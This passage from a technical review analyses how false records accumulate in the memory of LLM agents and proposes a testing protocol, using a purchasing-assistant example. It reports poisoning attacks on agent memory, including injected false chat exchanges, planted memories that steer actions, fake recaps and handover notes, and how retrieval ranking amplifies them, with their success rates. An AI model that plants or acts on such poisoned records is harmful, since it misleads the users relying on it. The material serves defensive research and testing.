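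Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs, so some differences amount to a single run. The 47% without corrections was also unusually low, since the same set-up gave 79% in the 220 runs above. But when the researchers repeated the 15-record test with 220 runs per schedule, early corrections again did best and late ones worst.

For the purchasing assistant, this suggests checking payment terms while a supplier is new and memory holds only a few records about it. A correct invoice added a year later would be one record among many. These corrections only add true records, but deleting the false ones could still work at that point if someone can identify them.

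### What a similarity search changes

Everything so far assumes that the agent draws at random from the records on the subject. Most agents rank records by similarity to the question, and this changes the results more than anything else the researchers tried. They repeated the experiment with MiniLM, a small embedding model, on at most three models with ten runs each:

| False share at the start | Captured, random retrieval | Captured, similarity search |
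|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 100% |

The similarity search nearly eliminated capture when most records in the store were true at the start, and made it certain when most were false. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records in 59 consecutive comparisons, while random retrieval never returned the same eight twice in a row. The question doesn't contain the answer, so true and false records match it almost equally well, and new answers had no advantage over the records already at the top.

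Keeping the same eight records in the prompt breaks the loop, because the number of false records in the prompt no longer depends on their share of the store. The $1/k$ threshold therefore doesn't apply. If $j$ of the eight records are false, each new answer is false with the copy probability for $j$ false records, and the false share of the store drifts towards that probability. If the store starts with one false record among ten, at most one can be in the prompt, so the agent usually keeps answering correctly.

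Capture from mostly true stores fell gradually as the search filled more of the eight places in the prompt, with the rest filled at random. It was 45% when the search filled none of the places, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight. The rise from 15% to 20% is a difference of one run.

A similarity search won't always protect an agent from its own mistakes. The records in this experiment had nearly the same wording. Some systems store each answer with the question that prompted it. If a later user asks the same question, it would match those exchanges better than the original document, which is why Karunanidhi's false exchanges always ranked first. In such a system, the agent's own answers could fill the prompt, and the loop might be stronger than with random retrieval.

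### Stores that replace records

The starting point can matter less in the many memory systems that overwrite old records instead of keeping everything. In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a memory with four slots per task, whose contents the agent updates or replaces. The errors here are undeserved rewards, not false facts. If the agent retrieves an irrelevant memory during a task that happens to succeed, the memory gets credit and becomes more likely to be used again.

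Suppose that a sound slot goes wrong with probability at most $p$ at each update, and that a bad slot is put right with probability at least $r$. In the long run, the two flows balance, and the share of bad slots is at most

$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

If each update corrupts exactly 2% of correct slots and fixes 8% of wrong ones, the share of wrong slots settles at 20%. A memory that started entirely wrong would be about 28% wrong after 22 updates, and one that started entirely correct would rise toward the same 20%. But in a store that only grows, the first few records can determine the outcome.

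The formula assumes that $p$ and $r$ don't depend on how many slots are already bad. An agent that fills its slots from its own answers would probably make more errors as the share of bad slots rose. If it did, an overwriting store could have two outcomes as well.

### The memory as an urn

Mathematicians have long studied this kind of feedback with urns of coloured balls. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a model that adds one black or white ball at each step. The probability that the ball is black, $\pi(f)$, depends only on the current share $f$ of black balls. One proposed application is a growing memory, where black balls represent erroneous records and white balls represent correct ones.

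The share of false records stops changing on average where $\pi(f) = f$. If new records are false at a rate higher than $f$ just below such a point and lower than $f$ just above it, the share settles there. If the reverse is true, the share moves away from the point on either side.

In the simplest case, $\pi(f) = a + bf$. Here $a$ is the error rate when nothing in memory is false, and $b$ measures how strongly existing errors lead to new ones. For $b$ below 1, the false share settles at $a/(1-b)$, and its distance from that value shrinks by a factor of $(n_0/n)^{1-b}$ as the memory grows from $n_0$ to $n$ records. Two memories that both settle at 10% can recover at very different speeds:

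| Memory | False share at the start | After growing tenfold | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback ($a = 0.10$, $b = 0$) | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| Strong feedback ($a = 0.02$, $b = 0.8$) | 50% | 35% | 10% |

An agent with strong feedback can thus look permanently damaged when it is only recovering slowly. The $1/k$ threshold is a special case of the same model. For small $f$, new records are false at a rate of $kgf$, so $b = kg$. The false share grows when $b$ exceeds 1, which happens when $g$ exceeds $1/k$.

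If the model follows the majority of its retrieved records often enough, its store can end up either mostly true or mostly false. Franchini gives the example of customers who each ask three earlier buyers what they chose and follow the majority with probability $q$. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that retrieves three records. If $q$ is at most 5/6, the store ends up half false, whatever it contained at first. If $q$ is 0.9, it settles at about 15% or about 85% false, depending on the starting share of false records and, in a small store, on chance in the first few answers.

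This resembles the results of Chen and colleagues, but luck alone can't account for them. If it did, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes across runs by a factor of 2.83. The spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. The researchers conclude that successive answers within a run aren't independent, but they don't settle on a mechanism.

One possible explanation is that the copy probability differs from fact to fact. A model might tend to copy the false figure for one invented company but not for another, and that difference would persist in a store of any size. Franchini also analyzes urns whose rule is drawn once at the start and then stays fixed, and these behave the same way. The choice of fact explained about two thirds of the variation between runs, which gives this explanation some support.

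### Why the same gate can help or harm

The obvious defence is to check each answer before storing it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model five times how strongly the source text supports a candidate fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and store the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. They tested this on equal numbers of correct and false facts, so without the gate half of the stored test facts would be false. The published rates for Qwen2.5-32B correspond to these counts:

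| Test | Correct facts stored | False facts stored | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Shorter conversations (MSC) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% as the best the gate can achieve, because the synthetic texts are short and unambiguous. On real conversations, the gate let through 30% to 54% of the false facts, and on the longer conversations it also rejected 42% of the correct facts. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of false facts it let through fell to 19.0% on the longer conversations and 32.1% on the shorter ones.

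Even a leaky gate can matter a great deal in a feedback loop. If it accepts false candidates with probability $\alpha$ and correct ones with probability $\beta$, and a share $p$ of the candidates is false, Franchini shows that the false share of what gets in is

$$\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + \beta(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is small, this is about $p\,\alpha/\beta$, so the threshold for the copy probability rises from $1/k$ to $\beta/(\alpha k)$. With the acceptance rates from the two conversation tests, the threshold for an agent that retrieves five records would rise from 0.2 to between 0.35 and 0.39. The false share for the assistant with a copy probability of 0.3 would then shrink instead of growing.

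That calculation assumes the gate judges the agent's own answers just as well, and it probably doesn't. If the assistant reads a false record and answers "60 days", that record fully supports the answer. Zhang and Li didn't test this, because their candidate facts came from fixed texts and conversations, not from answers based on memory. They write that errors compound over a long run, but without the gate the false share in their synthetic test stayed at 50% throughout.

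Chen and colleagues tested a gate inside the loop that compared each new answer with the majority of the store. When one in ten of the starting records was false, the gate helped or made no difference for all five models. When nine in ten were false, it raised the false share to about 99.3% for every model, because it accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction. Differences between the models almost vanished, since even a model that answered correctly could not store its answer.

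The two results are compatible because the gates compared candidates with different memory contents. In the conversation tests, Zhang and Li put the correct facts into memory before the gate received any candidates. In the harmful half of the other experiment, nearly everything in memory was false.

Suppose that a gate accepts 90% of the answers that agree with most of the memory and 30% of those that don't, and that 40% of the agent's new answers are false. The formula gives:

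| What most of the memory says | False answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | False share of what gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow: 30 days (true) | 30% | 90% | 18% |
| Harlow: 60 days (false) | 90% | 30% | 67% |

A gate that compares the payment terms with Harlow's latest invoice avoids this problem, as long as the invoice is genuine, because the agent's earlier mistakes can't change the invoice.

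Labelling records by origin didn't help much when the agent stored its own answers either. Chen and colleagues found that a source marker changed the outcome only when it correlated with the truth, and some of the agent's own answers are right while others are wrong. Motwani's labels worked better because they separated trusted sources from untrusted ones.

### Repairing memory and repairing the conversation

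A wrong answer can also persist outside the memory store. If the assistant tells a user that Harlow allows 60 days, the user may then ask whether payment can wait until the end of next month, a question based on the error. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each path contributes in *When Errors Become Memories*.

The researchers wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and introduced one false answer at turn 3. Each conversation then continued in four versions, with the error in the memory, the user's next question, both or neither. A larger model played the user. The researchers kept only the 120 to 125 conversations per model in which the error had reached memory, so their results show what happens after an error is stored but not how often that occurs.

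The error became much rarer in ordinary conversation within 12 turns. When it had entered both ways, it raised the share of replies that contained it by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B one turn later, but by only 4 and 7 points after 12 turns. The effect shrank partly because the conversation moved on to other things. It lasted longer when the researchers asked about the fact directly or compared the probabilities of the true and false answers. Testing only an agent's normal replies can therefore miss an error that a direct question would reveal.

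For both models, the memory path had more lasting effects than the question path. The combined effect of the two paths was mostly no greater than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because a second path adds little once an error has entered through the first.

The researchers then tried repairs with Qwen2.5-7B, three turns after the error. They measured how much more often a direct question brought out the error than in the clean version:

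| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The result in the last row is unsurprising, because repairing both meant replacing the memory and the conversation with those of the clean version, which left almost nowhere for the error to remain. The middle rows are more useful, and they show that restoring the memory helped much more than restoring the conversation. However, an agent that continues the same conversation after its memory is repaired can still pick up the error from its own earlier messages. Starting a new session would prevent this.

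The error gradually disappeared from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry. This doesn't show that the agent with separate entries gave more wrong answers, because the comparison measured whether the error was still in memory, and an entry that nobody deletes will always be there. Both models are small, and a stronger one might notice the contradiction sooner.

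### Keeping observations and discarding conclusions

Deleting a false record may not be enough if the agent can infer the same mistake from its other records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An agent stores a mistaken rule, acts on it and logs what it did. Someone deletes the rule, but the agent later infers it again from the logs.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs and the outcomes of past tasks but not the lessons. For each new task, the agent either uses the relevant logs directly or derives fresh guidance from them, and it discards that guidance afterwards. The researchers compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks, after ten rounds of practice in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop):

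| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The numbers are the share of new tasks that the agent completed. Discarding the guidance raised this share in all four cases, but success rates can't distinguish between guidance that contained errors and sound guidance that didn't fit the new task. The direct evidence for error reproduction is a statistical association between earlier and later guidance, which Wang and colleagues describe as consistent with that mechanism.

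The purchasing assistant could likewise store Harlow's invoices and work out the payment terms from them each time. Its wrong answers would then not be stored, so it couldn't retrieve them when answering later questions. Logs of past tasks are a weaker safeguard than invoices because they include actions influenced by the agent's earlier mistakes.

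## Modelling the damage as accumulated exposure

A developer who knows how many false records enter memory each round may want to predict accuracy ten or fifty rounds later. The experiments on false facts each tested only a few amounts of false information, so the developer would need an equation to make that prediction. Researchers have published equations for parts of the process, but only one comes close to linking accuracy to the errors accumulated in memory.

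### A published equation for self-written errors

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, derived this model for an agent that stores its own mistakes. The agent writes database queries to answer questions from BIRD, a public benchmark. It saves every attempt with its own verdict on whether the query was right. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar attempts along with their verdicts.

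Let $p$ be the share of the memories marked right that are actually wrong. The agent's error rate is

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p,$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong memories raise it. The agent marks a wrong answer as right with probability $\ell$ and a right answer as right with probability $s$. Among new memories marked right, the wrong share is therefore

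$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s},$$

and the memory settles where $q(p) = p$.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$ from the agent's logs. With these values $p$ settles at 0.45, compared with 0.42 in the real memory. If wrong memories had no effect on later answers, $p$ would be 0.28. The researchers take the gap between 0.28 and 0.42 as a sign that errors compound.

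The close match is weak evidence for that. About 46% of the agent's attempts were wrong, and this figure gives $p$ by arithmetic alone:

$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.76}{0.46 \times 0.76 + 0.54 \times 0.90} = 0.42.$$

The result would be the same whatever caused the errors, because the equation only had to roughly match the average error rate, and the researchers had estimated its parameter values from the same run.

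The figure of 0.28 is doubtful too, because it depends on the assumption that the agent would err only 32% of the time without feedback from memory. An agent with no memory at all erred 47.6% of the time. The 32% comes from questions for which none of the retrieved attempts was a mistake marked as correct, and those questions may have been easier. The slope $\kappa$ stayed positive within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad.

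Asadolahi and colleagues also recalculated the slope as if the agent had retrieved eight attempts instead of four, and it rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The agent can't have copied the extra four, which were never in its prompt, so part of the slope probably reflects hard topics, on which old and new answers both tend to be wrong. A direct intervention gives better evidence of harm. When the researchers withdrew the "right" verdict from attempts that an automatic check had flagged, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%.

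### Accuracy after each round

For false records that arrive from outside, the following is a simple illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Accumulated exposure after round $t$ is

$$E(t) = \lambda E(t-1) + x(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the number of false records added in that round and $\lambda$ is the share of earlier ones still in the store. The general update rule that Yang and colleagues use in MemoryDojo allows for merging and rewriting, whereas this one assumes that false records just add up and fade at a constant rate.

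If the store also holds $B$ true records on the subject, the false share is $f = E/(E+B)$. An agent that retrieves $k$ of these records at random misses all the false ones with a probability of about $(1-f)^k$. Suppose that meeting at least one false record spoils an otherwise correct answer with probability $u$. With a clean accuracy of $A_0$, accuracy is then

$$A = A_0\left[1 - u\left(1-(1-f)^k\right)\right].$$

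*MEMSAD* (2026), a study of detecting poisoned records, similarly defines an attack's overall success as the rate of retrieval times the rate of use.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has 100 true records of Harlow's payment terms and retrieves five records at a time. Five false records arrive each round, $u$ is 0.6 and clean accuracy is 0.9. After round one, the false share of records, $f$, is 5/105, or 0.048, and the chance of retrieving at least one false record is 0.22. Accuracy falls to $0.9 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.22)$, or about 0.78.

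| Round | False records, none fade ($\lambda = 1$) | Accuracy | False records, 20% fade each round ($\lambda = 0.8$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.54 | 17 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.43 | 22 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.38 | 25 | 0.54 |

If nothing fades, the first round lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and the tenth by about one, because by then most prompts already contain a false record. Accuracy can't fall below 0.36, since 40% of the otherwise correct answers stay correct even when every prompt contains a false record. With $\lambda = 0.8$, exposure levels off at $x/(1-\lambda) = 25$ records, when as many fade each round as arrive, and accuracy levels off at 0.54.

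### One false record or several

Some experiments exposed the model to false content for every question. In these experiments, one minus the ratio of poisoned to clean accuracy is a rough estimate of $u$.

| Test | Content | Estimate of $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-4o | One false sentence | 0.07 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | The same sentence ten times | 0.30 |
| Trivia, Llama-2-13B | One false sentence | 0.57 |
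| Trivia, Llama-2-13B | The same sentence ten times | 0.81 |
| Chat history in Aegis, Claude Sonnet 5 | Three false exchanges | 0.65 |
| Notes rewritten overnight | Wrong details in some copies of the answer | 0.47 |
| Notes rewritten overnight | Random text in place of some copies | No loss |

The trivia results are from Fastowski and Kasneci, and the Aegis result is from Karunanidhi. The others are from *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), in which an agent rewrote its notes from partly corrupted conversations. These estimates cover questions with at least one intact copy of the answer. The agent answered 40% of them correctly when other copies contained wrong details, 79% when they contained random text, and 75% when nothing was corrupted. The model seems to have detected the random text. Its notes marked content as corrupted 112 times in one run with random text and once in a run with wrong details.

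A value of 0.6 is therefore plausible for facts the model can't check. It is also at the low end of the rates Pulipaka and colleagues found for planted memories meant to steer an agent's actions. Once such a memory was in the prompt for a related task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 60% of cases and Gemini 3.1 in 89%.

But $u$ also rises with the number of copies, while the equation treats a prompt with one false record like a prompt with five. A better version gives each number of false records its own probability of spoiling the answer:

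$$A = A_0\left[1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j)\,u_j\right].$$

Here $P(j)$ is the chance that exactly $j$ of the $k$ retrieved records are false. The table compares three ways $u_j$ might depend on $j$. In all three, we assume that five false records out of five spoil 60% of the answers and that nothing fades.

| How the model responds | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false record does as much harm as five | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
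| Harm is proportional to the number of false records | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Only a false majority does harm | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

A model that follows the majority looks almost unharmed after five rounds and then loses accuracy faster, so an early test would underestimate the later damage. Asadolahi and colleagues' data fall somewhere between the first two rows. Their straight line predicts a 70% error rate when all the retrieved attempts are wrong, but the actual rate was 61%, so the harm per wrong attempt shrinks as the number of wrong attempts grows.

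Accuracy never recovers in any of these versions as the false share rises. To reproduce the downturn in Liu's curve for authority bias, $u_j$ would have to fall when all the retrieved records agree. Adding that is not yet justified, because the effect disappeared in 15 later runs.

The logarithmic decline that Wang and Sun found is harder to explain with the basic equation. Their prompts contained every old value, so the chance of encountering one was already 100% after the first update. The equation would therefore predict no further loss, but accuracy kept falling. To fit this result, $u$ would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of competing records for an assistant that reads its whole memory, though if the assistant retrieves only five records, $u$ could grow only until all five are false.

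### When the search favours some records

The assumption of random retrieval fails most clearly. Each store in Karunanidhi's test held three false records among about 250, and the agent retrieved 15 records per question. A random draw would have included a false record for about one question in six. Even if every such draw had led to a wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen only from 85% to about 71%, but it fell to 30%.

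The simplest correction gives false records a weight $w$ in the search:

$$f = \frac{wE}{wE+B}.$$

With $w = 10$, each false record is as likely to be drawn as ten true ones combined. The assistant's accuracy would then fall to 0.43 after one round, instead of the ten rounds it would take with $w = 1$. With $w = 0.1$, ten rounds would do as much damage as one round with $w = 1$.

A constant weight still implies that more false records do more harm, but doubling the number of attack questions had no significant effect in Sunil and colleagues' re-test of MINJA. A random draw of three records from six correct and two false ones would include a false record 64% of the time, or 83% with four false ones, but the reported retrieval rate for GPT-4o mini was about 27%. The equation should include the probability that the best-matching false record outranks the $k$th-best true one, to allow for a search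 that ranks false records below correct ones. Adding reworded false records can raise this probability, though exact copies can't.

It is also unclear which records belong in $B$. In Gao and colleagues' tests, making the store ten times larger with mostly unrelated records lowered attack success by less than half. Unrelated records should therefore count towards $B$, but with much less weight than true records on the same subject.

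### When true records disappear

The worked example lets false records fade while all 100 true ones stay. Suppose instead that 20% of both fade each round and nobody adds new true ones. After ten rounds, the store holds about 11 true records and 22 false ones, and accuracy is 0.36. That is worse than the 0.43 without any forgetting. The true records need their own equation,

$$B(t) = \mu B(t-1) + y(t),$$

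where $y(t)$ is the number of true records added and $\mu$ is the share of earlier ones that remain. If $\mu = \lambda$ and the numbers added stay constant, the false share ends up at $x/(x+y)$, whatever the rate of fading. Forgetting everything equally fast only changes how soon the store gets there.

Other models of memory give similar results. In RoMeRL, Yang and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for stores that overwrite records, with rates of corruption and repair in place of $x$ and $y$. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) models the flow of good and bad plans through the memory of an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The final balance between good and bad plans depends on how well the agent's checks distinguish them. The rate at which the agent tries new plans instead of reusing old ones affects only how quickly the memory reaches that balance.

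A memory system can also fade only the records it flags as suspicious, but it will flag some harmless ones. The system in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) therefore restores records that turn out to be harmless. On a medical-records agent, accuracy was 85.0% at the best recovery rate tested and 67.4% without recovery, while attack success stayed the same. On a second agent, accuracy was 61.2% at the best rate and 38.0% without recovery, and one type of attack again succeeded every time. A single $\lambda$ for false records would not account for the accuracy lost when harmless records fade.

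Replacing a true record with a false one also removes the true information. *StateWise* (2026) changed one record in each of 150 tasks and kept everything else fixed. On one of its two measures of success, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with the record removed. Corrupting the record was only modestly worse than removing it. Deleting all the false records reduces $E$ to zero, so the equation predicts a full recovery to $A_0$. But in these tasks the agent would still lack the information it needed, so $A_0$ has to be lower when the relevant true records are gone.

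Clean accuracy can also change without an attacker. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), four models managed their own memory in OpenCode, a programming agent. Accuracy rose above the level without memory, then declined. By step 400, GLM 5.2 was back at that level and DeepSeek V4 Pro was below it.

Limited memory space can lower an agent's accuracy even without poisoning. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) followed an agent with a cap on its stored rules through a series of subjects. Its accuracy on 96 engineering questions improved early, then fell back towards its level without memory. In the case the study examines most closely, rules from later subjects had pushed out the rules on thermodynamics. If $A_0$ is fixed, the model counts such losses as poisoning damage. The poisoned agent therefore has to be compared with a clean control at the same round,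 which replaces $A_0$ with $A_0(t)$.

### Timing and the agent's own answers

The exposure equation also makes a prediction about timing. Suppose that 50 false records enter over ten rounds and the test comes after round ten. If nothing fades, accuracy is 0.43 whether they arrive early or late. If 20% fade each round, late arrivals do more harm at the time of the test:

| When the 50 false records arrive | Accuracy after round ten ($\lambda = 0.8$) |
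|---|---|
| All in round one | 0.75 |
| Five in each round | 0.56 |
| All in round ten | 0.43 |

Some experiments found the opposite. Misleading content did more harm when it arrived early, both with Letta in MemoryDojo and in the website tasks.

Early content has more time to shape what the agent does and writes. To include this, the equation needs another source of false records:

$$E(t) = \lambda E(t-1) + x(t) + c(t),$$

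where $c(t)$ is the number of false answers that the agent stores in round $t$. Correct answers join $B$.

This term also explains why early corrections worked better in the 150-round experiment by Chen and colleagues. In a simple example, a store of ten records, nine of them false, grows to 160. Fifteen of the additions are verified true records, and the rest are the agent's own answers, which are false at the same rate as the records in the store at the time. The final false share is about 36% if the corrections come early, 68% if they are evenly spread and 82% if they come late. If the agent's answers didn't depend on the store's contents, the order of the additions would not affect the final share.

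Even with this term, the equation gives one curve where the experiment found two outcomes, mostly true stores and almost wholly false ones. Chen and colleagues put little weight on their own equation for the average, which is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\gamma(f) - f}{n},$$

with $\gamma(f)$ as the chance of a false answer when a share $f$ of the store is false. For four of the five models, it predicted that the store should get cleaner, yet most of their runs ended in capture.

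Simulating separate runs worked better. The researchers replaced each model with a rule that gave false answers at the rate measured for each number of false records retrieved. The simulated capture rates for the five models were 12%, 48%, 60%, 62% and 100%, while the real models were captured in 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 of three runs, respectively. With so few runs, almost any similar set of rates would fit, but the simulations also ranked the models correctly when each had 44 runs.

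The copying also has to increase with the number of false records retrieved. When the researchers replaced the model with a random process that gave a false answer 30% of the time, 113 of 300 simulated stores ended between 35% and 50% false, compared with only 7 of the 220 real stores. For an agent that stores its answers, $c(t)$ should therefore be a random number whose average depends on what the agent has just retrieved, and the forecast should be a range of outcomes.

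### Semantic density and token growth as warning signs

The exposure equation needs to know which records are false, and a developer usually doesn't. A warning sign that could be read from the store itself would be more practical. One candidate is semantic density, the average similarity between all pairs of records:

$$\rho = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Each $e_i$ is the vector that represents record $i$. A store full of similar records may make it hard for the search to find the right one. If so, density should rise before accuracy falls.

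Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested this on 805 snapshots of memory stores from 13 memory methods, released with the study of continuously updated memories. They chose density and 13 other measures before looking at accuracy, then used an algorithm to find the turning points in each series. Only seven series had a turning point in both density and accuracy, and density's median lead over accuracy was zero. The best of the other measures, the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour, turned 50 tasks before accuracy did, but the result wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

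With so few pairs, the test could have missed a real effect. A second analysis used the first checkpoint after peak accuracy as its reference, which allowed more comparisons:

| Measure | Series compared | Median lead (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stored items | 49 | 50 |
| Number of tokens | 54 | 50 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 51 | 50 |
| Similarity of the most similar 1% of pairs | 25 | 75 |
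| Semantic density | 16 | 0 |

Local crowding changed early, but so did the size of the store, which is much easier to measure. The store was bound to grow before its accuracy peaked, so an early change in size doesn't show that size causes the decline.

Gupta and colleagues then trained classifiers on the snapshots and applied them to new runs of up to 5,000 crafting tasks. For stores with a size limit, which showed no collapse, 56.9% of the classifiers' decisions were false alarms. After one agent's success had fallen to zero, the classifiers detected the failure in only 18% of their decisions.

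Token growth predicted that failure well. The agent put its entire memory into every prompt, and its model, GPT-5.4 mini, accepts at most 272,000 tokens. The memory held 258,952 tokens at the last checkpoint with any success and 291,064 at the next. A straight line through the first two checkpoints predicted that the memory would reach the limit at task 2,055. It did so around task 2,102, a difference of 2.2%.

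This forecasts when a prompt becomes too long, not when memory becomes misleading. The model's interface rejected the overlong prompts, and the researchers counted each rejection as a failure. Before then, the agent solved only 4% to 8% of the 50 test tasks, so the fall to zero meant losing two to four tasks. An agent that retrieves five records of limited length doesn't have this problem, however large its store grows.

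Neither the average similarity between records nor the growth of the store would have revealed Karunanidhi's attack. Three false exchanges among 250 genuine ones form only 3 of the 31,878 pairs with one another, too few to move the average similarity much, and they make the store only about 1% larger. The false share of the store, which Zhang and Li call the contamination rate, was equally uninformative at 1.2%. The false share of the retrieved records is closer to what the model reads. But MemoryDojo's results with Letta showed that how often false content reaches the prompt isn't enough to rank agents by damage either.

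## Testing an agent's memory for integrity failures

An agent's memory loses its integrity when it holds or returns content that no reliable source supports. A developer can test for this by adding known false records to some copies of the memory store and comparing the agent's answers with its answers from unaltered copies. The protocol below suits an agent that answers factual questions, such as the purchasing assistant. It should run only on copies, with no access to real payments or customers.

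### Facts, questions and controls

The test needs facts that the agent can learn only from its memory, such as the payment terms of 50 suppliers. If the model already knows the answers, a good score may hide a badly poisoned store. For each fact, the developer writes a plausible false value and three questions:

- One depends on the fact, such as when Harlow's invoice is due. It measures the direct damage.
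- One concerns the same supplier but not the fact, such as Harlow's delivery address. It shows whether false records push useful ones out of the prompt.
- One concerns something else entirely. It shows whether the damage spreads, as it did in the quiz version of MINJA.

Every run starts from the same saved copy of the memory store. The agent answers all the questions before anything new enters memory and again afterwards, so a change in accuracy can't be due to differences in question difficulty.

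| Run | What enters memory | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | Ordinary sessions only | How accuracy changes without any injected text |
| Second clean control | The same sessions again | How many answers change by chance |
| Harmless text | The same sessions, plus true statements that don't bear on the tested facts | What extra text does by itself |
| False records | The same sessions, plus the false statements | What false content does on top of that |

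The second clean control is necessary even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word. Chen and colleagues accidentally ran one of their 150-round experiments twice at that setting, and two of the three capture rates differed between the repeats by one run in 15.

The harmless statements should match the false ones in number, length and subject, and should enter memory the same way. If accuracy on the payment questions is 90% in the clean control, 84% with harmless text and 60% with false records, the extra text accounts for 6 of the 30 points lost and the false content for the other 24. Without the harmless run, the developer would attribute all 30 to the false content. That could be a serious mistake, because in Piehl and colleagues' tests of Mem0, meaningless text did almost as much harm as contradictions.

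Test questions can also change the memory being tested, because many agents save their own answers. The agent should answer them using a copy of the memory that the developer deletes afterwards. In separate runs, the developer can keep the saved answers to see whether the agent makes its own mistakes worse.

### Dose, rounds and timing

Testing only one dose of false records can mislead, because a model that follows the majority of its retrieved records may look safe with one false record per fact and fail with three. Testing one, three and ten false records per fact, and asking questions after rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20, would show whether accuracy falls at once, steadily or only past some point. The developer should compare each result with the clean control at the same round, because a growing store can lower accuracy even without poison.

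It also helps to give the same number of false records on different schedules. If ten false records in one round do as much harm as one in each of ten rounds, the harm probably depends on the total. If the results differ, the memory system may be merging similar records, or the agent may be adding mistakes of its own between rounds.

Early and late injections differ in two ways. An early false record enters a smaller store, and it is older by the time of the final test. Three runs can separate these effects:

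| False records enter in | Questions follow after | Rounds in between |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 10 | 9 |
| Round 1 | Round 20 | 19 |
| Round 11 | Round 20 | 9 |

The runs with nine rounds in between differ in how much the store held when the false records arrived, and the two that end after round 20 differ in the age of the false records. Yang and colleagues compared first-session with midpoint injection, which changed both the amount stored and the age of the false records, so their comparison can't show which one mattered.

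### Repeating a falsehood and answering correctly

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four orchestration frameworks, which are software that connects a model to tools, memory and other agents. They ran LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw on GPT-4o mini. Two of their twelve experiments concerned memory.

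In the first, false claims entered the conversation itself, presented for example as a recap or a handover note. The second used a persistent store with 84 clean records and 72 poisoned ones. The table shows how often each framework repeated the false claim and how often it answered correctly in the clean tests:

| Framework | False claim, same session | Clean accuracy, same session | False claim, persistent memory | Clean accuracy, persistent memory |
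|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

In the session test, no framework produced the false claim when nobody had injected it, which rules out the model making the claim anyway. The study doesn't describe a run with harmless text of equal length, so it can't show how much the extra text alone would have lowered accuracy.

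OpenClaw repeated the fewest false claims in both experiments, but it also gave the fewest correct answers. An agent that often fails to use what it has read will also repeat fewer falsehoods. Within a session, the rate of false claims was 1.09 times clean accuracy for OpenClaw and 0.89 times for LangChain. By that rough measure, LangChain was more resistant.

With persistent memory, each of the four frameworks retrieved a poisoned record for 82.3% of the attacked questions. The rates match because the frameworks shared one search index. A shared index is useful in a test because any difference in the answers must then arise after retrieval. Assuming the frameworks gave false answers only when they retrieved a poisoned record, between 55% and 60% of those retrievals led to a false answer.

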